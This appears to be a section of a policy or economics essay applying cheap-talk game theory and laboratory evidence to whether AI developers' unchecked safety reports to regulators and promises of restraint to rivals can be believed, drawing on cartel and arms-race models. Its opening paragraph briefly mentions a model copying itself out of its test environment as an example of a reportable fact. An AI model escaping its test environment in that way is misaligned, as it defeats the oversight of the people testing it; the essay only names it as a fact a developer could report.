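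Full honesty is possible when the facts come in large steps. If danger could only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, a developer with a bias below 1/8 would always tell the truth, because the next lower claim would produce a delay further from the one it wants. A developer may therefore answer more honestly when asked whether a model copied itself out of its test environment than when asked for an overall risk score. The steps have to be in the facts themselves, because if a form groups a continuous risk into "low", "medium" and "high", a developer whose risk is just above a boundary is still tempted to choose the lower box.

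### When a developer wants more delay

A developer may also want more delay than the regulator would choose. In the race game, a developer that intends to race gains if fear of the danger makes its rival hold back. An established company may welcome a rule that costs it little and keeps out smaller competitors. Critics allege this motive when they accuse leading developers of regulatory capture.

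If the developer wants a delay 0.05 longer than the regulator does, the three ranges reverse. The cut-points are 0.133 and 0.467, and the delays are 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. The developer's reassurance is precise because it is unlikely to understate the danger, but its strongest warning covers every model above 0.467. A regulator that mistook this developer for one that wanted less delay would respond to that warning with a delay of 0.933 instead of 0.733. If the developer expected this mistake, it would change its reports again, and neither set of ranges would describe them.

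The regulator therefore needs to know the direction of the developer's bias before it can interpret a warning, and Crawford and Sobel assume that it knows this. One clue is which company would be delayed if the regulator believed the warning. A developer that reports a danger in its own nearly finished model, and would lose sales if believed, probably favours less delay. The same developer may favour more delay when it describes the dangers of a technique that only its rivals use. Its position in the race also matters, since a company that has fallen behind may come to favour a general pause that it would have opposed when it was ahead.

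Even when a developer is too biased for a regulator to believe its reports of how much danger there is, it can sometimes be believed about which of two models is safer. Wolitzky gives an example, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The same arithmetic applies to a developer with two models and a regulator that will approve at most one. Each model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is the regulator's minimum standard, which the developer doesn't know. The developer only wants an approval, no matter for which model. If it says nothing, the regulator expects a safety of 1/2 from either model and approves one half the time. If it truthfully names the safer model, that model's expected safety is 2/3, and so is the chance of approval.

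The developer is indifferent between naming the right model and the wrong one, because the regulator would believe either answer equally readily. Wolitzky therefore doubts that such equilibria are robust. If one of the two models were expected to be even slightly more profitable, the developer could name that model regardless of the facts.

### Private notices and public ones

Rivals, investors and employees also read what a developer publishes. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) observes that the same public signal can mean different things to AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators, and argues that stated ethical commitments cannot by themselves signal ethical intent. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) work out when a second audience makes a sender more or less honest.

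In their model there are two possible states of the world and two audiences, each of which chooses between two actions. Suppose that a developer's model is either dangerous or safe, and that the audiences are a regulator and a rival. Whatever the truth, the developer wants the regulator to think the model safe, so that it can release it, and wants the rival to think such models dangerous, so that the rival will wait. The table gives illustrative values for what the developer gains by telling each audience the truth instead of the opposite:

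| | Regulator alone | Rival alone | Both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is dangerous | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Model is safe | 3 | −2 | 1 |

If the developer reports privately, it would lie to the regulator when the model is dangerous and to the rival when the model is safe, so neither should believe it. In public, it has to tell both the same thing. Telling the truth then gains the developer 1 whether the model is dangerous or safe, so both can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It works only if alarming the rival is worth more to the developer than reassuring the regulator when the model is dangerous, and less when it is safe.

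An audience can also undermine honesty. Suppose the developer and the regulator largely agree, so telling the regulator the truth is worth 1 to the developer in both states, but the rival's column reads 3 and −3. The regulator can believe the developer in private, but in public the developer would call a safe model dangerous, because the truth would gain it 1 with the regulator and lose it 3 with the rival. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. If honesty towards the regulator were worth 4 instead of 1, the public statement would be credible, and the rival would learn something the developer could not credibly tell it in private.

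Their example is a firm that always wants to discourage a competitor from entering its market but can speak credibly to investors. If the firm cares more about investors, its public statements also inform the competitor. If it cares more about the competitor, investors can no longer rely on what it says in public. Their paper suggests that treaty talks might lose all content if every negotiating statement were public.

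A developer may prefer to say nothing even when a public statement would be believable. Suppose the regulator, without any information, would permit a release and the rival would wait. Under the payoffs in the table, the developer then gets 3 by staying silent, whether its model is dangerous or safe, and 1 by telling the truth in public. A duty to make a public statement would help the regulator in this case. In the subversion case, however, the developer would have reported honestly in private, and the same duty would make its report worthless.

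*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, supports the basic idea. People conveyed more information in games with an honest equilibrium than in games with only an uninformative one, and adding a second audience changed what senders told the first.

### Asking several developers

A regulator could ask a second developer to comment on the first one's report, but whether this helps depends on what each developer wants. Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) considers a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the latter case, an extended debate that allows rebuttal may lead the experts to reveal everything they know.

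When developers all want shorter delays, consulting a second one does not make the first more honest. The second can still be useful if it has run tests that the first has not, a case the model leaves out because it assumes both experts already know the facts. To get more honest reports, the regulator needs somebody who knows the facts and leans towards caution, such as a rival that would like the leader to stop, but outsiders of that kind rarely have access to the test results.

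In theory, a regulator could get the truth even from two developers with similar biases by asking both for the value of *t* and, if they disagree, imposing a delay that both would hate. Neither then gains by lying while the other tells the truth. But the regulator will be willing to impose that delay only if any disagreement leads it to believe something extreme about the danger. An early draft of Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (1999) shows that such equilibria fail if the experts have even a tiny chance of being mistaken. This is a problem here because two developers testing AI models would often disagree by accident.

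Lu (2017) studies several senders reporting on a single quantity when each may observe it with a little noise. The senders are not fully honest and report only ranges, as a single sender would. The best senders to consult have small biases in opposite directions.

Battaglini (2002) proves that when a decision-maker has two questions to settle, two senders can usually reveal everything, even if their conflict with the decision-maker is arbitrarily large. Suppose the regulator must set both a delay and a level of security against theft. Developer A wants a shorter delay than the facts warrant but agrees with the regulator about security, while B wants weaker security but agrees about the delay. The regulator can ask A about security and B about the delay, and both will answer truthfully. If each developer is biased on both questions, the regulator can still ask it about the combination of the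 two on which their interests match.

The method fails if the two biases are proportional. If A and B both want a shorter delay and weaker security in the same ratio, each can honestly report only one combination of the two facts, and it is the same combination for both, so the regulator can't recover both facts. In Battaglini's theory, any difference between the ratios is enough for the method to work. In practice, a small difference would help little, because working out both facts from reports of two nearly identical combinations would greatly magnify any error in the reports. Companies that sell similar products under similar rules may well have nearly proportional biases.

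Battaglini also assumes no limit to how extreme the facts can be. Wolitzky reports a result by Ambrus and Takahashi that full honesty can fail where such limits exist. If high danger on one question rules out high danger on the other, A can distort its answer about the second to allow a more favourable answer about the first.

Battaglini's draft cites the 1977 US House debate over the Clean Air Act. Environmentalists supplied evidence about health and said little about jobs, while the car industry argued almost entirely about unemployment. Congress learned a good deal from the two sides together, although each had presented evidence selectively. By analogy, an AI regulator might learn more from a developer and a civil-society group that care about different consequences than from two developers that care about the same ones.

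### Leaving the decision to the developer

If asking produces only vague answers, the regulator might do better to let the developer decide. The economist Wouter Dessein argued in 2002 that a decision-maker should prefer this to asking for advice unless the bias is large compared with their own uncertainty. The regulator's average losses in the Crawford-Sobel model illustrate the argument:

| Bias | Ask, then decide | Let the developer decide | Let it decide, with a minimum delay of *b* |
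|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.10 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

A developer that makes the decision always chooses a delay too short by *b*, so the regulator loses *b*². (This allows a developer with a very safe model to release it ahead of schedule. Without that option, the losses in the third column would be slightly smaller.) If the regulator instead decides after receiving one of two possible messages, it loses *b*² + 1/48. It corrects the bias on average but treats very different models alike. Letting the developer decide is better whenever a report would have given the regulator any information, and it remains better than an uninformed delay of 1/2 until the bias reaches about 0.29. Setting the minimum delay that Goltsman and colleagues recommend reduces the regulator's loss further.

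This argument for self-regulation assumes that a developer's bias stays the same whoever decides, which is probably false when developers are racing. A developer that has to wait alone falls further behind its rivals each week, so it wants a short delay. If its rivals must wait too, it can want a delay closer to the one the regulator wants. The power to impose a common delay may therefore reduce the bias, and so make developers' reports more informative. The squared loss also treats releasing too early as no worse than releasing equally late, which few people would accept if an early release could cause a catastrophe.

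Whether the regulator makes the decision or delegates it to the developer also affects what the developer tries to find out. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who chooses what to learn. If he also has the power to decide, he investigates only what would be best for himself. If he has to persuade someone else, he knows that the listener will discount advice based on such self-serving information, and under some conditions he gathers information equally useful to both. Asking for advice is then better than delegating. A developer free to set its own release date might test mainly for faults that would harm it commercially, but one that needed a regulator's agreement would have more reason to run the tests that the regulator cares about.

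### What people do in the laboratory

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested the Crawford-Sobel model on UCLA students. In each round, a computer picked 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 at random and showed the number only to the sender, who then sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most when their choice matched the secret number, and senders earned most when the receiver's choice exceeded it by a fixed amount, *d*, which both players could see. No two players met twice, and the computer assigned roles afresh each round.

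The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 players. Average earnings per session ranged from about $10 to $32, plus a $5 fee for showing up. The theory predicts complete honesty when *d* is 0.5 and uninformative messages when it is 4. For values in between, it predicts that the sender will reveal only a range. When *d* is 2, for instance, the sender should reveal only whether the secret number is 1, the value that a sender who wants high choices has least reason to fake. The table compares the most informative equilibrium with the players' actual behavior. The correlations show how closely messages tracked the secret number, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

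| Bias *d* | Number and message: predicted | Actual | Receiver's points: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 |

As Crawford and Sobel predicted, senders conveyed less as the bias grew. But they conveyed more than the theory predicted in every version except the one where it predicted complete honesty. When *d* was 4, the secret number averaged 3.25 among senders who sent the message "5". The average would have been 5 if the message were uninformative, so a receiver could have learned something by discounting the claim.

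The messages contained real information, but receivers did not discount them enough. When *d* was 4, receivers averaged 65.8 points, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5.

Cai and Wang explain the pattern by differences in sophistication. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed the message. More calculating senders named the number they wanted the receiver to choose, and some receivers allowed for this by subtracting *d* from the message. About three-quarters of the players fitted one of the types in this scheme.

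Later experiments have found much the same. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* summarizes 25 years of them. People convey less information as interests diverge, but instead of reporting ranges, as the theory predicts, they tend to exaggerate by adding some amount to the true number. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also found that participants in Taiwan were more honest than the theory predicts, although behavior came closer to equilibrium when the game had only three possible numbers.

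That last result is a reason to expect less surplus honesty from companies than from students. A developer's notice to a regulator may pass through executives, lawyers and communications staff who have time to work out how the regulator will read it, whereas a student decides in a few moments and may dislike lying to a stranger. Far more money is also at stake. But a company cannot misreport a test as easily as a student can type a false number, because the engineers who ran the test know the result and some of them may object or disclose it.

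Unlike a regulator, the receivers in the experiment knew the sender's exact bias and saw the true number at the end of each round. Even so, in a session of 31 rounds with *d* at 4, Cai and Wang found no clear sign that the players learned to behave as the theory predicts.

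## Can a promise to hold back persuade a rival?

A promise to hold back is a statement of intention, so a rival has to judge whether the developer means it and whether the developer will still want to keep it when the time comes.

### Two tests of a promise

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement about the speaker's own plans. The statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if only a speaker who intends to carry out the plan would want the listener to believe it.

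In their example, Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together in a town with three equally good restaurants. Susan says she is going to the second one. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were really going somewhere else, she would have no reason to send him to the second restaurant. Her statement passes both tests, so Roberto can rely on it.

A promise to hold back in the race game does worse. The table shows what a developer gets at two levels of danger:

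| Danger *p* | Rival holds back, developer keeps its promise | Rival holds back, developer races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 | 4.00 | 1.28 |
| 0.45 | 3 | 2.75 | 0.61 |

At 0.2, a developer whose rival holds back gets 4 by breaking its promise to hold back and 3 by keeping it. The promise is therefore not self-committing, and the rival should ignore it. Even if the rival believed the promise, it would race, because it too would get 4 by racing and 3 by holding back.

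At a danger level of 0.45, the promise is self-committing, because a developer that expects its rival to hold back gets 3 by holding back too and 2.75 by racing. But it is not self-signaling. A developer that secretly plans to race would make the same promise, because it gets 2.75 if its rival holds back and 0.61 if its rival races. The same problem arises at every level of danger short of certain catastrophe, because a racing developer gains when its rival holds back.

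### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise of this kind should persuade nobody. Farrell and Rabin illustrate his argument with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. Artemis says she will hunt stag. Even if she plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to believe her, because she gets 8 instead of 7 if Calliope hunts stag. She would say the same thing whatever her plans, so Calliope learns nothing from it. Calliope should hunt stag only if she is at least 87.5% sure that Artemis will, so if she was less sure than that before the promise, she should still hunt rabbits.

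One reply is that Artemis may not have made up her mind before she speaks. Farrell and Rabin point out that talk can change the speaker's own incentives by changing what she expects the listener to do. If Artemis thinks Calliope will believe her, she does better by hunting stag. The reply is partly circular, since it works only if Artemis expects to be believed and Calliope knows that she does. But it suggests that a promise to delay a training run is more persuasive while the developer can still change its plans than after it has secretly started the run.

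How much persuading a developer needs also depends on the danger. In the race game at a danger of 0.45, a developer prefers to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 18% likely to do the same, but at 0.41 it needs to be 68% sure. When the danger is high, a promise may not have to be very convincing, because a developer with only modest confidence in its rival's restraint would hold back anyway.

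Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument strong but suspect, without offering a proof, that talk would still help a good deal in getting both hunters to hunt the stag. A model in which the parties are unsure of each other's motives provides a stronger theoretical reply.

### How a small doubt spreads

In the race game, each developer knows exactly what its rival stands to gain, but real developers don't. At a danger of 0.45, a rival that privately valued a clear lead at 6 instead of 5 would race no matter what anyone promised. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that a tiny chance of meeting such a rival can make a race certain, but that talk can prevent most of these races.

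In their model, two countries choose at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each has a cost of building, *c*, that only it knows. A country that falls behind loses *d*, and a country that gets ahead gains *μ*. The payoffs are:

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | −*d* |
| Build | *μ* − *c* | −*c* |

The cost is always below *d*, so a country that is sure its rival will build wants to build too. A country whose cost is below *μ* builds regardless of what its rival does. Every other country's first choice is for neither side to build.

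Suppose *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.08, and costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8. Then only 1% of countries are committed to building. But a country with a cost of 0.15 now faces a 1% chance of losing 10, and it would rather build than take that risk. So would every country with a cost below about 0.18, so 2.2% of countries build. This raises the risk for the rest, and countries with slightly higher costs decide to build too. The total rises to 3.8%, then 5.7%, then 8%. After 11 rounds of this reasoning more than half of countries build, and after 14 they all do. The only equilibrium is for both countries to build, even though there is a 98% chance that neither is committed to it.

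Baliga and Sjöström call the condition for this result the multiplier condition. It holds if a country with any given cost of building wants to build when it expects every country with a lower cost to build. If countries with low costs are rare enough, the fear stops spreading before it reaches every country.

The fear also cannot spread if one country's motives are public knowledge. Suppose everyone in the example can see one country's cost. Unless that cost is very low, the other country has no reason to fear the first, and there is an equilibrium in which neither builds about 97% of the time. By this reasoning, a single developer whose intentions everyone understood could do a lot to calm a race.

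### Who says "dove" and who says "hawk"

Now suppose each country can use cheap talk to announce that it is a dove or a hawk before it chooses. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race is certain if aggressive countries say "hawk" and peaceful ones say "dove". An aggressive country would rather pass for a dove, because calling itself a hawk would only provoke the rival.

They find an equilibrium in which three groups of countries behave differently. With the numbers above, the groups are:

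| Cost of building | Share of countries | Says | Then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.12 ("very tough") | 14% | Dove | Builds |
| 1.12 to 1.58 ("fairly tough") | 6% | Hawk | Refrains if the rival also said "hawk", otherwise builds |
| Above 1.58 ("normal") | 80% | Dove | Refrains if the rival also said "dove", otherwise builds |

A very tough country wants its rival to refrain, and 80% of rivals will if it says "dove", compared with 6% if it says "hawk". A normal country also says "dove", because saying "hawk" would lead to a race with almost every rival. A fairly tough country cares most about doing the same as its rival. Saying "hawk" removes its doubt about what will happen, since both countries refrain if both say "hawk" and both build if only one does. Two countries that say "hawk" can trust each other because a country committed to building would have said "dove".

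After two countries have both said "dove", each still faces a 15% chance that the other will build. That is enough to make a country build if its cost is below 1.55. But the countries with costs between 1.12 and 1.58 have all said "hawk", so every sincere dove has a cost above 1.58. A 15% risk is too small to make those doves build, so fear cannot lead more and more of them to do so.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of a race approaches zero as committed builders become rarer. The same numerical example shows how rare they have to be:

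| Countries committed to building | Neither builds | One builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 4% | 1% |

Without talk, both countries would build every time in all three cases. Talk therefore helps a great deal, but when 1% of countries are committed builders, a sincere dove still falls victim to an insincere one more than a fifth of the time. Baliga and Sjöström show that no talk can prevent this entirely, because a committed builder will never admit that it is one. In one worse equilibrium, countries avoid a race only about half the time even when committed builders are extremely rare. In the uninformative equilibrium, they always race.

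If AI developers behaved this way, a conciliatory notice could come from the developer most willing to hold back or from the one most determined to win. Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler as an example of the second kind. In 1935 he signed a treaty limiting the German fleet to 35% of the British one, but he did not intend to respect it. Hostile rhetoric would also be a poor guide to a developer's intentions, since in the model it comes from countries that would rather match their rival's restraint than race alone.

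The result holds only if nearly every developer has little temptation to race alone. If the danger in the race game is 0.2, every developer is a committed racer. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and Baliga and Sjöström agree that talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma.

### When the doubt is about the danger itself

In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) reach a much gloomier conclusion. In their model, the two countries are unsure which game they are playing, which depends on a single number. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if the number is zero or less, and a stag hunt if it is above zero. In the paper the number represents the balance between attack and defence, but it could equally represent the danger of racing to build AI. Each country receives its own reading of the number, which may be slightly wrong.

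Suppose the two countries' readings can differ by up to one point, and each country wants to cooperate only if its partner is at least 75% likely to do so. A country with a reading below −1 knows that it is in a prisoner's dilemma and defects. Its partner will therefore cooperate only if it is at least 75% sure that the first country's reading is above −1, which requires the partner's own reading to be at least −0.5. The first country can work this out, so it will cooperate only if it is at least 75% sure that its partner's reading is at least −0.5, which requires its own reading to be at least 0. Each further step of this reasoning raises the minimum by another half point, without limit. The two countries will therefore defect even if both are certain they are in a stag hunt and certain that the other is certain.

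Talk does not solve this problem, because a country whose reading falls just short of the level needed for cooperation would send any message that would persuade its partner to cooperate, and then defect. The partner could not tell it from a country with a slightly higher reading. Acharya and Ramsay prove for their main examples that talk fails if only one country can speak and it has any finite number of possible messages. If both can speak but each has only two possible messages, talk fails when a country gains little enough by matching its partner's cooperation. They leave open whether richer conversations between the two could succeed.

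Acharya and Ramsay trace the difference between the two results to the source of the doubt. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, the doubt is about each country's own motives. Some countries care more than others about matching their rival, so they have reason to send different messages. When the countries are instead unsure about a fact that affects both, they don't differ in this way, and they all have the same reason to deceive. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) call the two problems mistrust, which is doubt about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, and misunderstanding, which is doubt about what each side believes the other believes.

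Acharya and Ramsay also assume that a country that defects always prefers its partner to cooperate, which is Aumann's objection in a different form. In an example without this assumption, each country gets 12 if both cooperate and 8 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7. A country that means to defect now prefers its partner to defect too, so it has no reason to promise cooperation falsely. The promise is self-signaling, and a message from one side is enough to make cooperation possible. But Acharya and Ramsay consider such payoffs implausible in a security dispute, and the payoffs do not fit an AI race either.

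Their result also requires cooperation to stay risky however high the reading, but in the race game, holding back becomes less risky as the danger grows. Just above a danger of 0.4, a developer must be almost certain that its rival will hold back before it does the same. It needs to be only 50% sure at about 0.42, and 18% sure at 0.45. Once the required confidence drops below 50%, the chain of fear stops. If two developers could measure the danger with only small errors, and both put it clearly above 0.42, they would hold back without any promise. With these payoffs, Acharya and Ramsay's argument undermines restraint only between about 0.4 and 0.42. It would apply much more widely with payoffs like those of the two hunters, where each must be 87.5% sure that the other will cooperate.

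A promise therefore helps more with mistrust than with misunderstanding. If two developers each privately believe the danger is high but doubt that the other agrees, they would probably gain more from running the same tests and looking at the results together than from exchanging promises.

### What a confidential mediator can add

Hörner and colleagues explain why a confidential mediator can do better than direct talks. In their model, two parties dispute a prize worth 1, and each privately knows whether it is weak or strong. Suppose, for example, that each is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that open conflict destroys a fifth of the prize. Two equally matched parties then expect 0.4 each from a conflict, while a strong party expects 0.64 against a weak one. A strong party would therefore rather fight a weak rival than accept half the prize, but would rather accept half than fight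 a strong rival.

If the parties tell each other the truth directly, a strong party will demand 0.64 from a weak one, so a weak party is tempted to claim strength. The only way to discourage this is for two parties that both claim strength to fight fairly often. In the best truthful arrangement, two such parties fight 82% of the time, and the overall chance of conflict is 21%.

A mediator hears from each party privately. When one is strong and the other weak, it recommends an equal split 31% of the time and a split of 0.64 to 0.36 otherwise. A strong party advised to split equally cannot tell whether its rival is weak or strong, and the odds make it just willing to accept. A weak party now loses less by admitting its weakness, so the mediator needs less conflict to keep it honest. The overall chance of conflict falls to 14%.

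A developer that had fallen behind might admit it to a regulator but not to the leading developer, which could use the admission to demand better terms. The regulator could then propose equal restraint without revealing who was ahead.

The mediator also has to be willing to let talks fail. In the example, it abandons talks in 57% of the cases in which both parties are strong. If it always kept seeking an agreement, a weak party could claim strength at no risk. Hörner and colleagues concede that mediation may do no better than direct talk if the mediator cannot commit to ending talks. This would be awkward for an AI regulator, which would have to let two leading developers race when it might still have talked them out of it.

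Confidentiality is also less useful for some secrets than for others. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in mediation when the parties' private information was about how much conflict would harm them rather than who would win. On this reasoning, a regulator could help more when developers hide how far ahead they are than when they hide how badly they want to win.

In *Mediating conflict in the lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested the theory with pairs of people who negotiated over a resource. Some told each other how strong they were, while others told a mediator. People were more honest with the mediator, as the theory predicts, but they did not reach peaceful agreements more often. The most peaceful mediated equilibrium was fragile, because even small departures from full honesty led to many more conflicts.

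### What people do with promises

The economist Gary Charness tested Aumann's objection in an experiment published in 2000. One player in a stag hunt told the other what they intended to do. When players sent the message before choosing, pairs usually reached the better outcome, contrary to Aumann's argument. When they chose first, the message was less effective. This supports the reply that a promise can work by changing the plans of the person who makes it.

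Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton obtained results more favourable to Aumann in 2001. They also found that talk moved players towards the better equilibrium, but its effect depended on the payoffs. Agreements were more fragile when each player wanted the other to take the risky option whatever they planned to do themselves. Developers in the race game are in the same position. The two experiments suggest that Aumann identified a real weakness in such promises but was wrong to think it makes them worthless.

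People also keep promises that are not self-committing. In a 2010 analysis, Daniel Balliet combined several decades of experiments on social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. He found that communication greatly increased cooperation on average, and that the effect was much larger when people talked face to face than when they exchanged written messages.

The explanation Farrell and Rabin suggest is that, when the stakes are moderate, people in a prisoner's dilemma often act as if they were in a coordination game, because they get some satisfaction from cooperating with someone who cooperates with them. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, who exchanged only numbers, mostly broke their pledges when the threshold was uncertain.

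### Statements by firms

A developer's safety notice is more like a written message than a conversation. Its readers have usually not met the people who made the promise, and those people may have left before the company has to keep it. A chief executive might feel bound by a personal assurance to a competitor, but the decision to resume training also involves a board, investors and staff who gave no assurance. The large effects of face-to-face discussion are therefore weak evidence about how well notices between companies can work.

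Competition law provides better evidence that talk between firms matters. Farrell and Rabin consider two firms that could both make more money if they both produced less. One tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The invitation is not self-signaling, because a firm that plans to cheat also wants its competitor to cut output. By Aumann's reasoning, it should be harmless. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law.

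Such collusion is an encouraging precedent in one respect, because the rivals jointly hold back even though they cannot enforce their agreement in court. But the firms in Farrell and Rabin's example deal with each other repeatedly, and each can return to full production to punish a competitor that cheats. An AI developer may be unable to punish a rival if it discovers the rival's secret training run only after the rival has gained a decisive lead.

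Developers that all want joint restraint may still disagree about its form. A company already selling a strong model might favour a pause in training, while one with a finished but unreleased model might prefer that everyone keep training and agree on limits to release. Farrell and Rabin describe a similar problem, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If they announce different destinations, both may be sincere but no closer to agreeing where to go. Russell Cooper and colleagues ran an experiment with a somewhat similar game and found that communication was much less effective when both players could make announcements than when only one could. A regulator with no power to enforce an agreement could still help by proposing the terms, which would give developers a single plan to accept or refuse.

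## Can repeated contact make unchecked reports work?

At a danger of 0.2, the race game is a prisoner's dilemma, and a developer that chooses only once has no reason to keep a promise to hold back. Developers that face the same choice repeatedly have more to lose, because each can hold back as long as its rival seems to do the same, and return to racing permanently if it discovers that the rival has cheated.

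### How much the future has to matter

Let *T* be a developer's payoff from racing against a restrained rival, *C* its payoff from joint restraint and *R* its payoff when both race. A number *d*, between 0 and 1, gives the weight of each round relative to the one before. If *d* is 0.9, a payoff in the next round counts for 90% as much as the same payoff now. Impatience lowers *d*, and so does any chance that the current round is the last.

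Suppose the rival takes *L* rounds to discover the cheating. The cheat gets *T* in each of those rounds and *R* in every later one. The first *L* rounds carry a share 1 − *d*ᴸ of the total weight, so cheating brings (1 − *d*ᴸ)*T* + *d*ᴸ*R* on average, while complying brings *C*. Complying is at least as good if

*d*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*).

At a danger of 0.2, *T* is 4, *C* is 3 and *R* is 1.28, so the right-hand side is 1/2.72, or about 0.37. If the rival discovers cheating after one round, *d* must be at least 0.37. If discovery takes three rounds, *d* must be at least 0.72. The table gives the minimum for other cases:

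| Danger *p* | Discovery after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.87 |

These figures assume, as a large simplification, that everyone loses one round's payoff in a catastrophe and the game then continues. If a catastrophe ended the game, the minimum at a danger of 0.2 would fall to 0.32 for discovery after one round and 0.55 for discovery after three. With *d* above about 0.63, a developer would not race alone even if nobody could ever discover it, because each round of racing would put its whole future at risk. Restraint would be easier, but only among developers that believed both that the danger was 0.2 and that a catastrophe would be final.

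The formula also assumes that the rival eventually finds out. A safety notice does not ensure this, since a developer racing in secret can keep reporting that it is waiting. The best theoretical case for unchecked reports comes from research on price-fixing, where firms face the same difficulty.

### How two unchecked reports can expose a cheat

Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna's *On Communication and Collusion* (2016) studies firms that agree to charge a high price but can secretly undercut each other. Each firm sees only its own sales, which vary a great deal by chance. When its sales fall, a firm can't tell whether a rival has cut its price or customers have bought less. After each period, the firms report their sales to each other at the same time, and nobody can check the reports.

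While both firms charge the agreed price, their sales rise and fall together because the same swings in demand affect both. A secret price cut weakens this link. The firm that cheats still knows its own sales, but it can no longer infer much from them about its rival's sales, so it does not know which report would match its rival's. If the reports disagree, the firms stop colluding.

A simplified version uses the payoffs of the race game at a danger of 0.2. Suppose each firm's sales are equally likely to be high or low. Their sales match 95% of the time if both firms comply and 60% of the time if one cheats. If their reports ever differ, both firms compete from then on.

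The two reports are informative only together. Each one alone is no more informative than a coin toss, so a firm that saw only its own sales would learn nothing about its rival's behavior. A firm that complied and had high sales expects a 95% chance that its rival will report high sales, so reporting truthfully gives it the best chance of a match. A firm that cheated has at most a 60% chance of a match, whatever it reports. Cheating adds 1 to a firm's payoff this round but raises the chance that cooperation ends from 5% to 40%, which is enough to deter cheating if *d* is at least 0.64.

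In general, if reports match with probability *q* when both comply and *q*′ when one cheats, *d* must be at least (*T* − *C*)/[*q*(*T* − *C*) + (*q* − *q*′)(*C* − *R*)]. Reports must therefore match often when both comply and much less often when one cheats. If compliant firms' sales matched only 70% of the time in this example, no value of *d* would be high enough.

In Awaya and Krishna's own model, each firm's sales can take any positive value, and the firms' sales are highly correlated when they charge the same price and less correlated when they don't. A price cut also takes some customers from the rival, which would help the firm that cut its price guess that the rival will report low sales. The model therefore requires each firm's sales to be noisy enough to keep this effect small. Under these conditions, talking lets firms come close to a monopoly's profits, which equally patient firms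 can't do without it.

The firms have to report simultaneously, because a firm that reported second could copy the first report. The scheme also punishes firms that haven't cheated, because, in the simplified example, a chance mismatch ends their cooperation after 20 rounds on average. If the firms forgave such mismatches, a firm that cheated could claim that its mismatch was also due to chance.

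The argument also applies beyond cartels. In a later paper on other repeated games, Awaya and Krishna mention organizations that base pay partly on colleagues' reports about one another, which are also unverifiable.

### What real cartels did

Several cartels relied on self-reported sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, derive conditions under which firms report their sales truthfully and then pay one another based on the reports. They find that this arrangement fits agreements in the markets for citric acid, vitamins and lysine (an animal feed additive).

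A firm that has to pay when it exceeds its quota is tempted to understate its sales. A payment scheme therefore works only if a low report also hurts the firm, for example by making the agreement more likely to collapse. Payments let the cartel deal with overselling without starting a price war.

The cartels suggest that unchecked reports can work, but they are a skewed sample. Economists know about them because the authorities caught them, and a cartel that collapsed after a few months of false reports would probably have left little trace. The firms also sold standard products to customers who could tell them what rivals were charging, so they had evidence beyond each other's reports.

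Openness can even make cheating easier. In *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017) show that a cartel can sometimes sustain higher profits when its members cannot see one another's actions and results, and they note that several recent cartels tried to keep such information private. A firm that knows how its rivals are doing can choose the most profitable moment to cheat. Similarly, a developer that learned from a notice that it was one short training run behind a rival might decide to hide that run.

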